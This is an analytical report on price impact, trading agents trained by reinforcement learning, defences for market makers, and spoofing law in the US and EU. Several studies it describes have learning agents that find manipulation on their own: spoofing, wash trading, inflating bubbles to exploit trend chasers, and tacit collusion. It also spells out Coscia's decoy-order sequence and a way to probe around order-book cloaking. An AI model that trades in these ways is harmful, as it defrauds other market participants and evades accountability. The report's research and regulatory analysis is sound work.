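Under the square-root rule, an order moves the price by about cσ√(Q/V), where Q is the size of the whole order, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the typical daily price change and c is a constant. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) estimated c for Apple shares over 178 trading days. The exchange's records do not identify traders, so the study reconstructed large orders from anonymous trades. It found a c of 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias, and the square-root rule fitted the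 data much better than a linear one. With a c of 0.69 and a typical daily move of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.14%, and an order four times as large moves it twice as far.

In older economic theory, starting with a model by Albert Kyle, a trade's price impact is proportional to its size. The exponent on size is therefore 1 under Kyle's rule, compared with 0.5 under the square-root rule. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) lists earlier estimates of this exponent, including 0.5 for London, 0.6 for the United States and 0.7 for Spain.

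Researchers disagree about why prices respond this way. One explanation is that other traders detect the large order and infer what its owner knows. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) tested this with Tokyo Stock Exchange data that identify traders, by shuffling the identities at random and assembling artificial large orders from trades by unrelated people. The artificial orders had the same impact as real ones, which suggests that the response is largely mechanical. If so, a manipulator's purchases should move the price about as much as an honest fund's.

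For the fund, price impact is a cost. If the price rises with the square root of the amount bought so far, the fund's average extra cost is two-thirds of the peak impact. On a $10 million order that moves the price by 0.14%, that is about $9,200. Learning agents can learn to hold back for the same reason. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained agents whose own trades moved prices, and the agents' behavior broadly matched that of a rational trader who allows for this impact.

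### When a round trip can pay

A manipulator wants its trades to move the price, an effect that the fund tries to avoid. In 2004, the economists Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl defined price manipulation as a round trip (a series of trades that starts and ends with no holding) with a positive expected profit. If the price has no trend of its own, any expected profit must come from the trades' effect on the price.

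Huberman and Stanzl proved that when trades' permanent impact on the price follows the same rule at all times, only a linear rule excludes manipulation. Each share must move the price by the same amount, whether it is bought or sold and however large the trade is. Any additional temporary impact need not be linear.

Suppose a share costs 100.00, and every 100 shares bought or sold move the price permanently by 0.10. Each trade happens halfway between the old and new prices, and the trader also pays half the spread, which is a cent a share. A trader buys 500 shares in five lots of 100 at an average of 100.25 before the spread, which lifts the price to 100.50. The trader then sells all 500 at once, also at an average of 100.25 before the spread, which pushes the price back to 100.00. The trader loses 10 to the spread. Selling in smaller lots gives the same result.

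Suppose each trade's permanent impact grows with the square root of its size, with 100 shares still moving the price by 0.10. The five purchases raise the price by 0.50 as before, but the single sale of 500 lowers it by only 0.22. The trader sells at an average of 100.39 and earns about 59 after the spread. Timber Hill's robot was an extreme case because it ignored the size of trades.

This does not mean that the square-root rule lets anyone make money in real markets. The measured rule applies to the total size of an order, so five purchases in quick succession should move the price about as far as one purchase of the same total. The impact also fades. Jim Gatheral included fading in a 2010 paper. In his model, buying at a rate v pushes the price in proportion to v^δ, and each push fades over time t in proportion to t^(−γ). He showed that excluding manipulation requires

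γ + δ ≥ 1

If larger trades have less impact per share, the impact must therefore fade fast enough. He also showed that exponential fading is compatible only with linear impact.

For the small trades that make up a large order, *The "double" square-root law* reports that impact grows with the square root of size and fades with the inverse square root of time. Both exponents are 0.5, which is exactly on Gatheral's boundary. Slower fading, such as the exponent of 0.168 in Jafree and colleagues' simulation, would make manipulation profitable before trading costs. Real markets are probably close enough to the boundary that the spread and fees determine whether a round trip is profitable.

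These results count only profits in the asset itself. A trader who also holds options on the asset can profit overall from a round trip that loses money, as India's regulator alleges the trading firm Jane Street did. The results also assume that everyone else responds to trades according to a fixed formula.

### A learner with 500 practice runs

Knowing that a profitable round trip exists does not tell a trader which one it is. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent could find one from a small amount of experience. Their simulated market has 21 steps and two impact rules:

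lasting impact of buying v shares = θ × v^δ

temporary impact = κ × v

Sales have the opposite effect. The model sets δ to 0.1, θ to 0.0001 and κ to 0.0003. If δ were 1, the expected result of any round trip would be −(κ − θ/2) times the sum of the squared trade sizes, so every round trip would lose money on average. When δ is below 1, a small enough round trip of the right shape always has a positive expected profit, because the temporary cost shrinks faster than the gain as the trades get smaller.

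The agent received only the time, the price and its own holding, and it trained on 500 simulated runs. Its competitor was a conventional program that was given the correct formulas but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from either 500 or 5,000 simulated large purchases. The program then calculated the best round trip from those estimates. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested the strategies on 1,000 new runs and repeated the estimation 100 times. They also calculated two benchmarks using the true parameters. One allowed a single buying speed followed by a single selling speed, and the other allowed any schedule.

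The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths of a price unit.

| Random price movement per step | Two speeds, true parameters | Any schedule, true parameters | Estimated from 5,000 | Estimated from 500 | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 13 | 23 | 13 | −1,071 | 5 |
| 0.0030 | 14 | 25 | 1 | −2,562 | 5 |
| 0.0168 | 32 | 48 | −4,082 | −5,942 | 11 |

At the middle level, only the learning agent made a profit that was statistically significant at the 5% level. Both benchmarks earned more on average, but their results varied much more. At the highest level, random movements were much larger than any profit. The conventional program probably lost so much because it underestimated the temporary cost and traded far too much.

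Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that a learning agent can find manipulation more efficiently than a program that knows the right model. But the comparison favours the agent, because its reward used the true κ, whereas the program had to estimate κ from noisy average prices. A single trade would reveal κ exactly, since the temporary cost in this market has no random component.

The agent also had help with the strategy. It learned to make small purchases for 20 steps, but it did not have to discover that it should close its position, because the rules made it sell everything at the last step. Its reward, as printed, adds the price of each share it buys, although buying uses up cash. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that this explains why it learned to buy. When they reversed the sign, it learned to sell first. Both directions are equally profitable in this market.

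The model's market is also unusually easy to manipulate. The price impact of a trade never fades, and the impact exponent δ is 0.1, far below the measured 0.5 to 0.7. Raising δ to 0.5 without changing the other parameters cuts the expected profit of the best two-speed schedule by about 95%. The model has no spread or fees. Even with δ at 0.1, a charge of about 0.0003 per share, a tenth of the typical one-step price change at the middle level, would make every two-speed schedule unprofitable.

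### An institution that learned to trade in cycles

Another paper from July 2026 reports much larger profits. Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, simulated one institution and 20,000 small investors, most of whom tended to buy after the price had risen for several days. The daily price change scaled with the square root of net demand, and the price also moved about 1% of the way back towards a fixed value each day. A small neural network chose the institution's trades. An evolutionary search repeatedly altered the network and favoured versions that earned more over 2,000 trading days.

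The institution earned an average of 37.7% over 20 test runs, while buying and holding lost 33.4%. In each run it went through 8 to 11 cycles of about 222 days, buying for about 26 days, pushing the price up for 38, selling for 130 and waiting for 28. During the push it bought and sold at the same time, which amounts to wash trading, or trading with itself. Zhou and colleagues had written a rule under which wash trades raised the price. When they removed this effect without retraining the network, the average return was 39.7%, compared with 36.7% in the matching run with it, so the profit did not depend on the wash trades.

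It is less clear how far the institution discovered the cycles by itself. The main text gives the final return as the reward, but the supplement also mentions a bonus for completing cycles. A version trained without that bonus still produced 6 to 11 cycles.

The word "necessary" in the title refers to a simplified pair of equations in which the institution trades towards a target holding. With square-root impact, the price and the holding settle into a permanent cycle once the institution's capital exceeds about 1.3% of the value of the tradable shares. Zhou and colleagues found no such cycle with the linear rule they tried. Manipulation could still be profitable under linear impact, because they found profitable strategies even when the institution had too little capital for a permanent cycle, and they don't report training an agent under a linear rule.

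Even the narrower claim is doubtful. In their equations, the impact rule affects whether a cycle starts only through its slope when net demand is small. The linear rule they tried is much flatter there than the square-root rule, so a steeper linear rule should also produce cycles.

The cycles barely changed when Zhou and colleagues removed the small investors' demand from these equations. The model doesn't specify who takes the other side of the institution's trades, and its price formula accepts trades of any size. Tsaknaki and colleagues' market works the same way. In both models, the agent exploits the price formula, so no trader can learn from losing to the agent.

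### Speculators who exploit trend chasers

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a study by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, explicitly identifies who loses. It describes a market with three main groups. Trend chasers buy when the price has risen and sell when it has fallen. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing but have limited means. A few informed speculators, played by learning algorithms, know about changes in the asset's value.

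These algorithms have a planning module that estimates how today's trades will change the conditions they face later. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes how they learned to buy more than the news justifies when the asset's value rises. The trend chasers then buy too, which pushes the price higher still. The algorithms then sell to the trend chasers, and the price falls back to the asset's true value.

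Trend chasers make manipulation possible even when impact is linear. In the earlier example, the trader bought 500 shares and raised the price from 100.00 to 100.50. If trend chasers then buy 300 shares, the price reaches 100.80. The trader sells 500 shares at an average of 100.55 and earns 140 after the spread, instead of losing 10. The trend chasers paid an average of 100.65 for shares that now trade at 100.30. Huberman and Stanzl's result does not rule this out, because the trader's purchases cause others to buy.

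Several speculators would find this harder to do together. Once the price is far too high, each wants to sell before the others do. If no large bubble forms, the group can do little to punish a speculator that deviated from the shared strategy. According to Dou, the algorithms overcame both problems without communicating, by using rules that made their behaviour depend on whether the price crossed certain thresholds. When trend chasing was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market less stable.

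Goldstein argues that such experiments are better evidence about real markets than experiments on people, because an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. But even if the algorithm behaves the same way in a real market, the trend chasers there may not behave like those in the experiment. They can change their approach after losing money, and a bubble of this kind requires enough of them to keep following the price.

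### A market maker that profits from an honest order

Jafree and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which an algorithm profits from the impact of someone else's order. They trained a market maker by reinforcement learning in a simulated order book and added an honest trader with a large order. This trader bought or sold about one share a second, or about 4.5% of the other trading volume. The researchers told the market maker when the large order was present and whether it was to buy or sell. A real market maker would have to infer this from the trades.

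The market maker's Sharpe ratio, which divides average profit by how much profit varies, rose from 39.6 to 150.4 during large buy orders and fell from 38.2 to −5.0 during large sell orders. The market maker typically held six shares during a buy order, four during a sell order and none otherwise. It seems to have learned to hold shares whenever a large order was present, which helps only when the price is rising.

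The market maker's profit did not make the honest trader worse off. The average cost of a large buy order, relative to the starting price, was 7.05 basis points without the market maker and 0.24 with it. For sell orders, the cost fell from 10.36 to 2.31. The comparison is rough, because the large order seems to have had only half as long to trade when the market maker was present. Under the square-root rule, halving the order's size would reduce a cost of 7.05 only to about 5. The market maker may also have steadied the price by adding orders that the honest trader could trade against.

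The large buy order leaks the fact that someone wants more shares and will keep buying them. A market maker that raises its price in response is right to do so, although the buyer would prefer it not to notice. In adversarial order flow, the trader wants the other algorithm to react and profits because the reaction is wrong.

Asking whether a trader would still place an order if nobody could react to it helps tell the two kinds of order apart. The fund would still buy its shares, and would probably pay less for them. The Norwegian traders would not have made their small purchases. Dou's speculators would still buy on good news, but would have no reason to buy more than the news justified. The same trader can therefore send both kinds of order within minutes.

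An investor who splits up a large order, as in Judge Webster's example, also misleads others about demand, but only to limit their reaction.

The test is harder to apply if price impact is mostly mechanical, as the Tokyo data suggest. A trader could then raise the price for profit by buying up the waiting sell orders, without misleading any other algorithm. That would still be trade-based manipulation, but it would be adversarial order flow only if the profit depended on how other algorithms responded.

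## Market makers built to withstand misleading orders

A firm can prepare a market maker for hostile traders by training it against an opponent that tries to make it lose money. In this method, called adversarial reinforcement learning, the two agents learn together, and one's gain is the other's loss. The opponent should find any weakness in the maker's strategy during training, when mistakes lose no real money.

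### A game against the market

Spooner and Savani brought this method to market making in 2020. They turned Avellaneda and Stoikov's model into a game of 200 steps. At each step, the maker chooses how far from the mid-price to place a buy order and a sell order for one unit each. An adversary sees the maker's inventory and sets three market conditions: the price's drift (its tendency to rise or fall), how often market orders arrive, and how quickly the chance of a fill drops as a quote moves away from the mid-price. Each condition has limits. For example, drift can move the price by at most 5 over a whole game, while random movements typically move it by about 2.

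In a one-step version of the game, the adversary's proven best strategy is to make the price fall as fast as possible when the market maker holds stock and rise as fast as possible when it is short. The market maker's best reply is to shift both quotes in the direction of the drift, which helps it get rid of its inventory. In the full game, an adversary that controlled only the drift learned the same strategy. Any inventory is therefore likely to lose money, so the market maker learns to avoid holding it even if its reward doesn't penalise risk.

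The table shows how makers with different training performed in an ordinary market without drift.

| Training | Average profit | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 | 1.42 |
| Fixed market, small inventory penalty | 66.1 | 7.4 | 8.94 | 1.44 |
| Fixed market, larger inventory penalty | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.60 |
| Random conditions | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 | 1.36 |
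| Adversary controls order arrival | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 | 1.46 |
| Adversary controls drift | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 | 1.43 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.44 |

Training against the full adversary cut the variation in the maker's profit by 44% and lowered its average profit by about 3%, while its spread hardly widened. Nearly all of the improvement came from the adversary's control of drift. An adversary that controlled only arrivals just kept customers away, and the maker learned nothing useful from it. A small inventory penalty gave most of the same benefit without an adversary, so the maker seems to have learned mainly to hold less inventory.

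### Clustered orders and the option to stop quoting

*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (Yang and Xu, 2026) adds two features of real markets. Trades arrive in clusters, because each one temporarily raises the rate of further trades. Trades also move the price against the maker: the price falls after the maker buys and rises after the maker sells. In a one-step version, the maker's best reply is to move each quote away from the mid-price by exactly the amount one trade moves the price. The adversary sets the strength of both effects along with the three original conditions. The maker uses a neural network with a memory of its last 40 observations, which should help it recognise a cluster.

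They compared market makers in 19 simulated markets by their average profit in the worst 10% of runs. The new method beat the older one in all 19 markets and beat training under random conditions in 18. The older method beat random training in only nine. In the standard market, the new method scored 14.6, the older one 8.2 and random training 9.4. In a harsh market with a rising price, few customers, clustered orders and strong price impact, the new method scored 10.7, the older one 4.5 and random training −1.4.

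Yang and Xu attribute the older method's ten defeats to clustering, strong drift combined with frequent trading, and liquidity conditions. Price direction explains more of them. The older method beat random training in all six markets where the price rose and lost to it in all five where the price fell. The randomly trained maker typically ended with a short position of about 1.5 units, versus about 0.5 for the older method, so it benefited more from falling prices.

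All of these makers also seem undertrained. Yang and Xu's standard market has the same settings as Spooner and Savani's, where the adversarially trained maker and the original Avellaneda-Stoikov rule each earned about 65. In Yang and Xu's tests, the older method averaged 20 and the new one 27. The comparison may therefore show which method learns faster rather than which is more robust after full training.

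Market makers can also limit their losses if they stop trading. The London Stock Exchange requires registered market makers to quote for at least 90% of continuous trading, and Deutsche Börse requires 50% of daily trading hours on a monthly average. These rules leave makers free to stop quoting some of the time, and Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, tested whether a maker could benefit from doing so. Against the full adversary, a maker that always quoted had a Sharpe ratio of 16.54. Letting it stop quoting raised the ratio to 16.61, and also letting it quote on only one side raised it to 16.64. The largest improvement in any setting was from 9.93 to 10.43. The makers still quoted on both sides more than 95% of the time, perhaps because each trade was for only one unit and one more trade could do little harm.

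### Adversaries that place no orders

In these three studies, the adversary has more power than any real trader because it controls the market's conditions. It can push the price down for an entire game at no cost, without placing orders, paying the spread or risking a fill.

But these adversaries cannot mislead the maker, so robustness to them does not establish robustness to misleading orders. The makers choose their quotes using only the time and their own inventory, and the model supplies the correct mid-price. Since they don't read the order book, they would not react to a false buy order for 1,500 shares, or to a genuine one that signalled a price rise. If a firm added order-book imbalance to the maker's inputs, its quotes would become more accurate, but a spoofer could then influence them in a way the training never covered.

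According to *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), Gašperov and Kostanjčar trained a market maker in 2021 against an adversary that shifted the maker's quotes directly, which reduced inventory risk and raised profit. A misleading order also shifts the maker's quotes, but the trader who places it might have to honour it.

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, tested a market maker against an opponent that posts its own quotes. They trained the maker in a market where an adversary controlled volatility and order flow, then froze the maker's strategy and trained a rival maker to reduce the first maker's reward. The first maker earned 506 on average when alone but 81 against the rival, which earned 261 and took 84% of the trades. The rival quoted closer to the mid-price,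 at an average distance of 1.48 compared with 2.52 for the first maker.

The first maker's training gave it little protection from this rival. That training may have been mild, because the adversary had learned to hurt a simple rule-based maker rather than the one being trained. The trained maker earned 24% more with the adversary present than in a steady market. In any case, the rival won by offering better prices, not by deception. Neither maker could see the other's quotes, and their orders did not affect the mid-price.

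Gu and colleagues studied the reverse case, training a spoofer by reinforcement learning against a market maker whose spread they set themselves. None of these studies took a market maker that reads the order book and trained it against an opponent that places false orders and risks having them filled. Such a study may not exist yet. It would need a simulator in which other traders react, such as ABIDES, and the training would prepare the maker for real markets only as well as the simulated traders imitated real ones.

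### Hiding the best prices

An exchange can also make misleading orders less effective by changing what traders see. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) proposes hiding the best few prices on each side of the book from everyone. Hidden orders still trade normally, and the exchange still reports every trade immediately. If it hides two prices on each side, the visible book starts at the third-best bid and ask.

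A spoofer who wants a false order to be seen must then place it further from the best price, where it has less influence. The spoofer also can't tell as easily how many genuine orders are ahead of the false one, which raises the risk that it will be filled. In a simulator, Nandi and colleagues compare this proposal with their own caps on how far displayed orders can move prices.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman tested the idea in a simulated market like the one described earlier, with 64 ordinary traders and one who could choose to spoof. Hiding part of the book greatly reduced the price rise that false orders caused. Once everyone could change strategy, spoofing became less common in most settings and disappeared in some.

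Hiding prices hurts honest traders who read the book, because they see some orders late and others never. Without a spoofer, the traders' total gains tended to fall as the exchange hid more prices, and when it hid four on each side, far fewer traders found the book worth reading. With a potential spoofer present, hiding one or two prices left ordinary traders better off if shocks to the asset's value were small or moderate. If shocks were large, information was often outdated by the time it appeared, and hiding even one price did more harm than good.

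Spoofers can partly get around the mechanism. Suppose the exchange hides only the best bid. A spoofer can place a buy order for one unit slightly above it, which makes the old best bid visible. The spoofer then places the large false order one tick below the revealed bid and cancels the small order. In the 2018 paper's simulations, this probing raised the spoofer's profit in every setting tested if the spoofer could make enough attempts. The number needed ranged from 1 to 19 per time step. The paper still concludes that the effort and risk of probing exceed the gains, but this relies partly on costs outside the simulation, such as the chance that repeated cancellations would attract attention.

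The simulation also had no market makers, which would probably lose more than other traders. Market makers need to know the best prices to set competitive quotes, and the queues at those prices are their most useful signal.

Some economists have proposed a fee for cancelling orders instead. Critics reply that it would discourage market makers, who constantly revise their quotes.

### What a maker gives up by discounting orders

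A market maker can protect itself without waiting for its exchange to act. The simplest defence is to ignore imbalance, but this is expensive. *The Market Maker's Dilemma* (2025) classes an imbalance above 0.5 as favourable for a buy order because gains tend to follow. The same imbalance is unfavourable for a sell order. In Gould and Bonart's data for Microsoft, an imbalance of 0.6 meant an 82% chance that the next price change would be upward. If the spread and each price change are one cent, a maker that sells at the ask earns half a cent relative to the mid-price but should expect the price to rise by 0.64 cents, so it loses 0.14 cents per share on average.

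The 82% figure comes from real trading data, so it already reflects any spoofing in them. A market maker that regularly re-estimates it will rely less on imbalance when spoofing becomes more common. This adjusts for the average amount of spoofing, but does not protect the market maker from a spoofer who targets it at a particular moment.

A more selective defence is to ignore only some prices in the order book, as book readers could in the simulation by Wang, Hoang and colleagues. When nobody was spoofing, ignoring the best bid and ask reduced the readers' average payoff by 1.2 to 1.5%, for example from 658 to 650, while ignoring the second-best or third-best prices barely reduced it. These readers also had their own estimates of the asset's value, so a market maker that relies on the book would probably lose more by ignoring prices.

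Market makers lose little by ignoring orders far from the best price, but those orders also help a spoofer less. In the same simulation, a trader who earned 483 without spoofing earned 525 with a false order just behind the best bid, 494 with one behind the second-best bid and 488 with one behind the third-best. Still, Fabre and Challet cite an earlier study that found real spoofing orders deep in the book. If makers ignored such orders, spoofers would have to place theirs closer to the best price and accept a higher risk of having them filled.

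A maker could also give less weight to new orders. *Two Price Regimes in Limit Order Books* (2021) found that 76% of limit orders lasted less than ten seconds but contributed little to the volume in the book, so a maker that ignored every order younger than ten seconds would still see most of the volume. However, much of that volume is far from the best price, and the maker would miss recent changes that help predict the next price move. Spoofers could also leave their orders in the book for longer. The Norwegian day trader in Eidesvik Offshore seems to have kept his first sell orders in the book for about 18 seconds, so this filter would have started counting them before he cancelled.

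*Exploring Microstructural Dynamics in Cryptocurrency Limit Order Books* (2025) uses a gentler filter that smooths out orders that appear and vanish quickly. It also samples the order book once a second instead of ten times. This removes noise from a forecast, but a market maker that updated its quotes so slowly would lose money to faster traders.

A wider spread helps protect a maker even if it can't identify false orders. In the earlier example, a false buy order raised the maker's bid from 100.00 to 100.01. A maker that quoted one cent further out would bid only 100.00 even when misled, so the spoofer would gain nothing over the ordinary best bid. A wider spread also helps cover losses to traders who follow imbalance. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such traders expose the maker to fills just before the price moves against it. But a maker with a wider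 spread would lose business to competitors with better prices, as the first maker did in Wang, Ventre and Polukarov's 2025 experiment.

A market maker could rely more on completed trades, which cost a misleading trader more than displayed orders do. Wang, Hoang and colleagues found that the effect of false orders faded faster when traders who read the order book set prices that were more likely to trade soon. They suggest that the additional trades gave these traders more accurate information. But trades alone misled Timber Hill's robot, so the market maker would also have to vary its response with the size of each trade.

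## The ban on spoofing and the question of intent

Market makers can only partly protect themselves from misleading orders, so much of the deterrence comes from the threat of punishment. In American futures markets, whether an order counts as spoofing depends on what the trader intended when placing it. Courts have applied this test to people who commissioned programs to spoof, but it is harder to apply to a program that learned to place misleading orders by itself.

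### Michael Coscia's two programs

In 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia hired a programmer to write two trading programs, which he ran for about ten weeks. The programs placed a small order at the price he wanted and much larger orders on the other side of the book. Coscia became the first person convicted under the American criminal ban on spoofing. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in which Judge Ripple described one round of the trading in copper futures.

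Coscia's program offered five contracts for sale at 32755, above the market price, and then added large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The five contracts sold. The program then bid 32750 for five contracts and displayed sell orders for 184 contracts, at 32770 and then 32765. It bought back the five contracts and cancelled the large orders. The whole sequence took about two-thirds of a second and gained one tick, worth $62.50 on five contracts. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and earned $1.4 million.

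The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy", which the programmer took to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms. The program cancelled the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, when the small order had filled, or when part of a large order traded. An honest market maker might also withdraw after a partial fill, fearing a better-informed trader on the other side. But the program had no rule to cancel Coscia's small orders after a partial fill, and when the regulator asked him why, he replied that this was just how it was programmed.

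The trading records supported the same conclusion. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. The jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

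On appeal, Coscia argued that the ban was too vague, since high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Ripple answered that prosecutors must prove that the trader intended, when placing an order, to cancel it. A stop-loss order, which sells once the price reaches a certain level, may never trade, but its owner wants it to trade if the condition is met, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. The distinction is less clear than Ripple suggests, because Coscia's cancellation rules were conditions too, and a few of his large orders did trade. But his rules served to prevent trades, and that revealed his intent.

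Coscia also argued that his orders could not be fraudulent because anyone could have traded against them. Ripple held that the scheme was deceitful because Coscia planned to cancel the orders. The same court later extended this reasoning in the case of the traders Chanu and Vorley. According to the ruling, as quoted by Securities Industry Commentator, placing an order signals an intent to trade, though it is not a promise never to cancel, and a trader who hides a plan to cancel makes that signal a half-truth.

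Navinder Sarao, who traded American stock-index futures from his parents' house in London, used a program that kept large sell orders a few ticks above the best ask. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and was sentenced to a year of home confinement in 2020. He too had told programmers what he wanted, so prosecutors in both cases could use the instructions to show intent.

### Three rules applied to three acts

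The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing in futures and similar contracts, and defines it as placing a buy or sell order while intending to cancel it before it trades. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those markets, said in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough to violate the ban.

For shares and other securities, section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans a series of transactions that creates actual or apparent active trading, or raises or lowers the price, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. This ban also requires intent, but the intent is to influence other people's trading, whether or not any orders are cancelled.

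Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation keeps the earlier directive's two tests, misleading signals and artificial prices, and applies them to any trade, order or other behaviour. It also keeps the exception for traders who have a legitimate reason and follow an accepted market practice. The article mentions algorithmic and high-frequency strategies, including orders that start or worsen a trend. Regulators can fine a trader for manipulation without proving intent, but a separate 2014 directive on criminal penalties requires proof of intent.

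| Act | Dodd-Frank spoofing ban | Section 9(a)(2) | Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order meant to be cancelled | Yes | Yes, if it forms part of a series with real trades | Yes, if likely to mislead |
| An order left to expire or fill | Only if the trader did not want it to trade | Depends on purpose, as above | Yes, if likely to mislead |
| Real trades made to move a robot's quote | No | Probably | Probably |

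The Dodd-Frank definition is hardest to apply to orders left to expire or fill. An order that lapses after a second differs little from one that Coscia's program cancelled after a set time, so expiry alone should not be a defence. But a trader may place a misleading order and still be happy for it to fill. In García Arenas's model, the market maker for Amazon shares manipulated only when it gained from such fills.

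Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, found something similar for a trader with 9,000 Intel shares to sell in five minutes. Without false orders, the trader's best strategy sold 24 lots of 300 shares with market orders and six with limit orders. When the trader could place false buy orders, faced no fine and other traders believed the orders, the best strategy sold 15 lots with market orders and 24 with limit orders. Nine lots of the false orders filled, and the trader resold those shares, often at a profit. This strategy earned about $3,600 more. A defendant could point to those nine lots as evidence that they meant to trade. That evidence would matter less under Article 12, because displaying far more demand than the trader has is likely to mislead even if some of the orders fill.

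Real trades made to move a quote fall outside the spoofing ban because the trader cancels nothing. Section 9(a)(2) fits them better. The small purchases from Timber Hill's robot were a series of transactions that raised the price, and the two men made them so that the robot would buy at a higher price. The section covers changes in price, which weakens the possible defence that the robot was always willing to buy and the purchases changed only its price. In Europe, guidance on the Market Abuse Regulation lists momentum ignition, in which a trader uses orders or trades to start a trend and then closes a position at the better price. The Norwegian acquittal came before these rules.

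### Enforcement in 2026

On 31 March 2026 the CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller, announced five priorities. One was disruptive trading (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026), which includes spoofing (Clifford Chance, 2026). Miller also said that the "era of regulation by enforcement is over", meaning that the agency would stop using individual cases to set policy. In May the agency replaced its policy on credit for firms that report their own violations and cooperate, according to Foley's *CFTC Division of Enforcement Issues New Cooperation Policy*. Spoofers still face prison. In June, *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison* (Appel, 2026) reported on a case involving what the headline calls an extensive scheme.

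These changes do not alter the definition of spoofing, but they may still affect cases involving learning agents. An agency that avoids making policy through enforcement cases is less likely to bring a novel case against a firm whose program learned to spoof on its own. Such a case may be more likely to begin with a firm reporting itself.

Fines also work differently on learning agents. In Cartea and colleagues' model of the Intel sale, the trader spoofs less as the expected fine rises and stops once the fine outweighs the gain. That trader takes the fine into account from the start, but a learning agent does so only if its owner subtracts a penalty from its reward, as Byrd did when he trained an agent against a spoofing detector.

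### Agents that nobody told to manipulate

Byrd's uncorrected agent spoofed with profit as its only goal. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023), Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman found that a trader can also profit from manipulation by making real trades. A benchmark is a published price, often an average of recent trades, that is used to calculate payments on other contracts. In their simulated market, one trader held contracts tied to a benchmark, while the others had no stake in it. The researchers tested simple manipulation rules for this trader and also had a program learn a strategy through deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose actions.

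The manipulator lost money on its trades but gained more on its contracts. For example, suppose the benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, 1,000 units have traded at an average of 100.00, and a trader holds contracts that pay the benchmark price on 5,000 units. If the trader buys another 100 units at 101.10, the benchmark rises to 100.10. The trader overpays by 110 on the purchase but gains 500 on the contracts, at the expense of the other side of those contracts. In the experiment, the combined gains of those trading in the market rose, including the benchmark payoff, because the people who paid it were outside the market.

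The three researchers and the law professor Michael Barr argue that laws based on intent are a poor fit for agents that can learn to manipulate without being told to. A firm can lawfully ask a program to make a profit and never find out how it did so. Unlike in Coscia's case, nobody would have asked for a decoy, so the programmer could not testify to such a request.

The experiment doesn't show that such manipulation would surprise a careful firm. The program's reward included the payout from the contracts, and its trades helped set the price that determined that payout. A compliance officer could spot that conflict of interest before the program placed an order. Byrd's agent is a better example of a hidden risk, since its reward was only its trading profit.

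Liability usually requires proof of intent and causation. In a 2021 article on machine learning and market manipulation, Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl argue that "black box" programs, whose reasoning people cannot readily follow, can make both impossible to prove. Causation would be difficult to prove even with a transparent program, because prices in modern markets result from many algorithms reacting to each other. The three researchers conclude that the existing framework needs reform. The dangers they identify include tacit collusion, in which programs learn to avoid competing without any agreement.

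Even when a trading program is a black box, investigators can test it in ways they cannot test a person. They can run a saved copy in a simulator where the other traders do not react, and check whether it still places the large orders. Some learning methods also estimate the long-term reward from each situation. If the estimated reward is lower whenever a certain order fills, and the program places the order anyway, the order is close to what Ripple meant by one nobody wanted to trade. García Arenas made this comparison for his market maker. The comparison would not identify a manipulator that gains from fills, and it requires the firm to have kept a copy of the program as it was on the day, which is difficult if the program never stops learning.

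A court would still need a person or firm to hold responsible. The firm's knowledge of what its program is doing may eventually supply the missing intent. Once staff have seen an alert about the program's orders, understood it and left the program running, the firm can no longer claim that it did not know. The gap in the American spoofing ban is therefore widest before anyone at the firm notices the problem.

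### Liability without intent

One answer is to make firms liable for what their programs do to the market, whatever anyone intended. Administrative fines under Article 12 already come close to this. The firm chose to use the program and keeps the profits, so it is reasonable that it bears the risk. But harmful effects are hard to separate from ordinary ones. An honest fund's large order also moves prices, and Fabre and Challet's screen could not distinguish a spoofer's order from an honest one with the same expected effect. A strict rule based on price effects alone would punish honest traders or discourage them from displaying orders.

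Under a negligence standard, liability would depend on whether the firm took reasonable care. The legal scholar Yesha Yadav argued in 2016 that negligence, intent and strict liability all work badly for algorithmic trading, partly because even careful firms' programs go wrong. Courts would also have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that firms keep secret.

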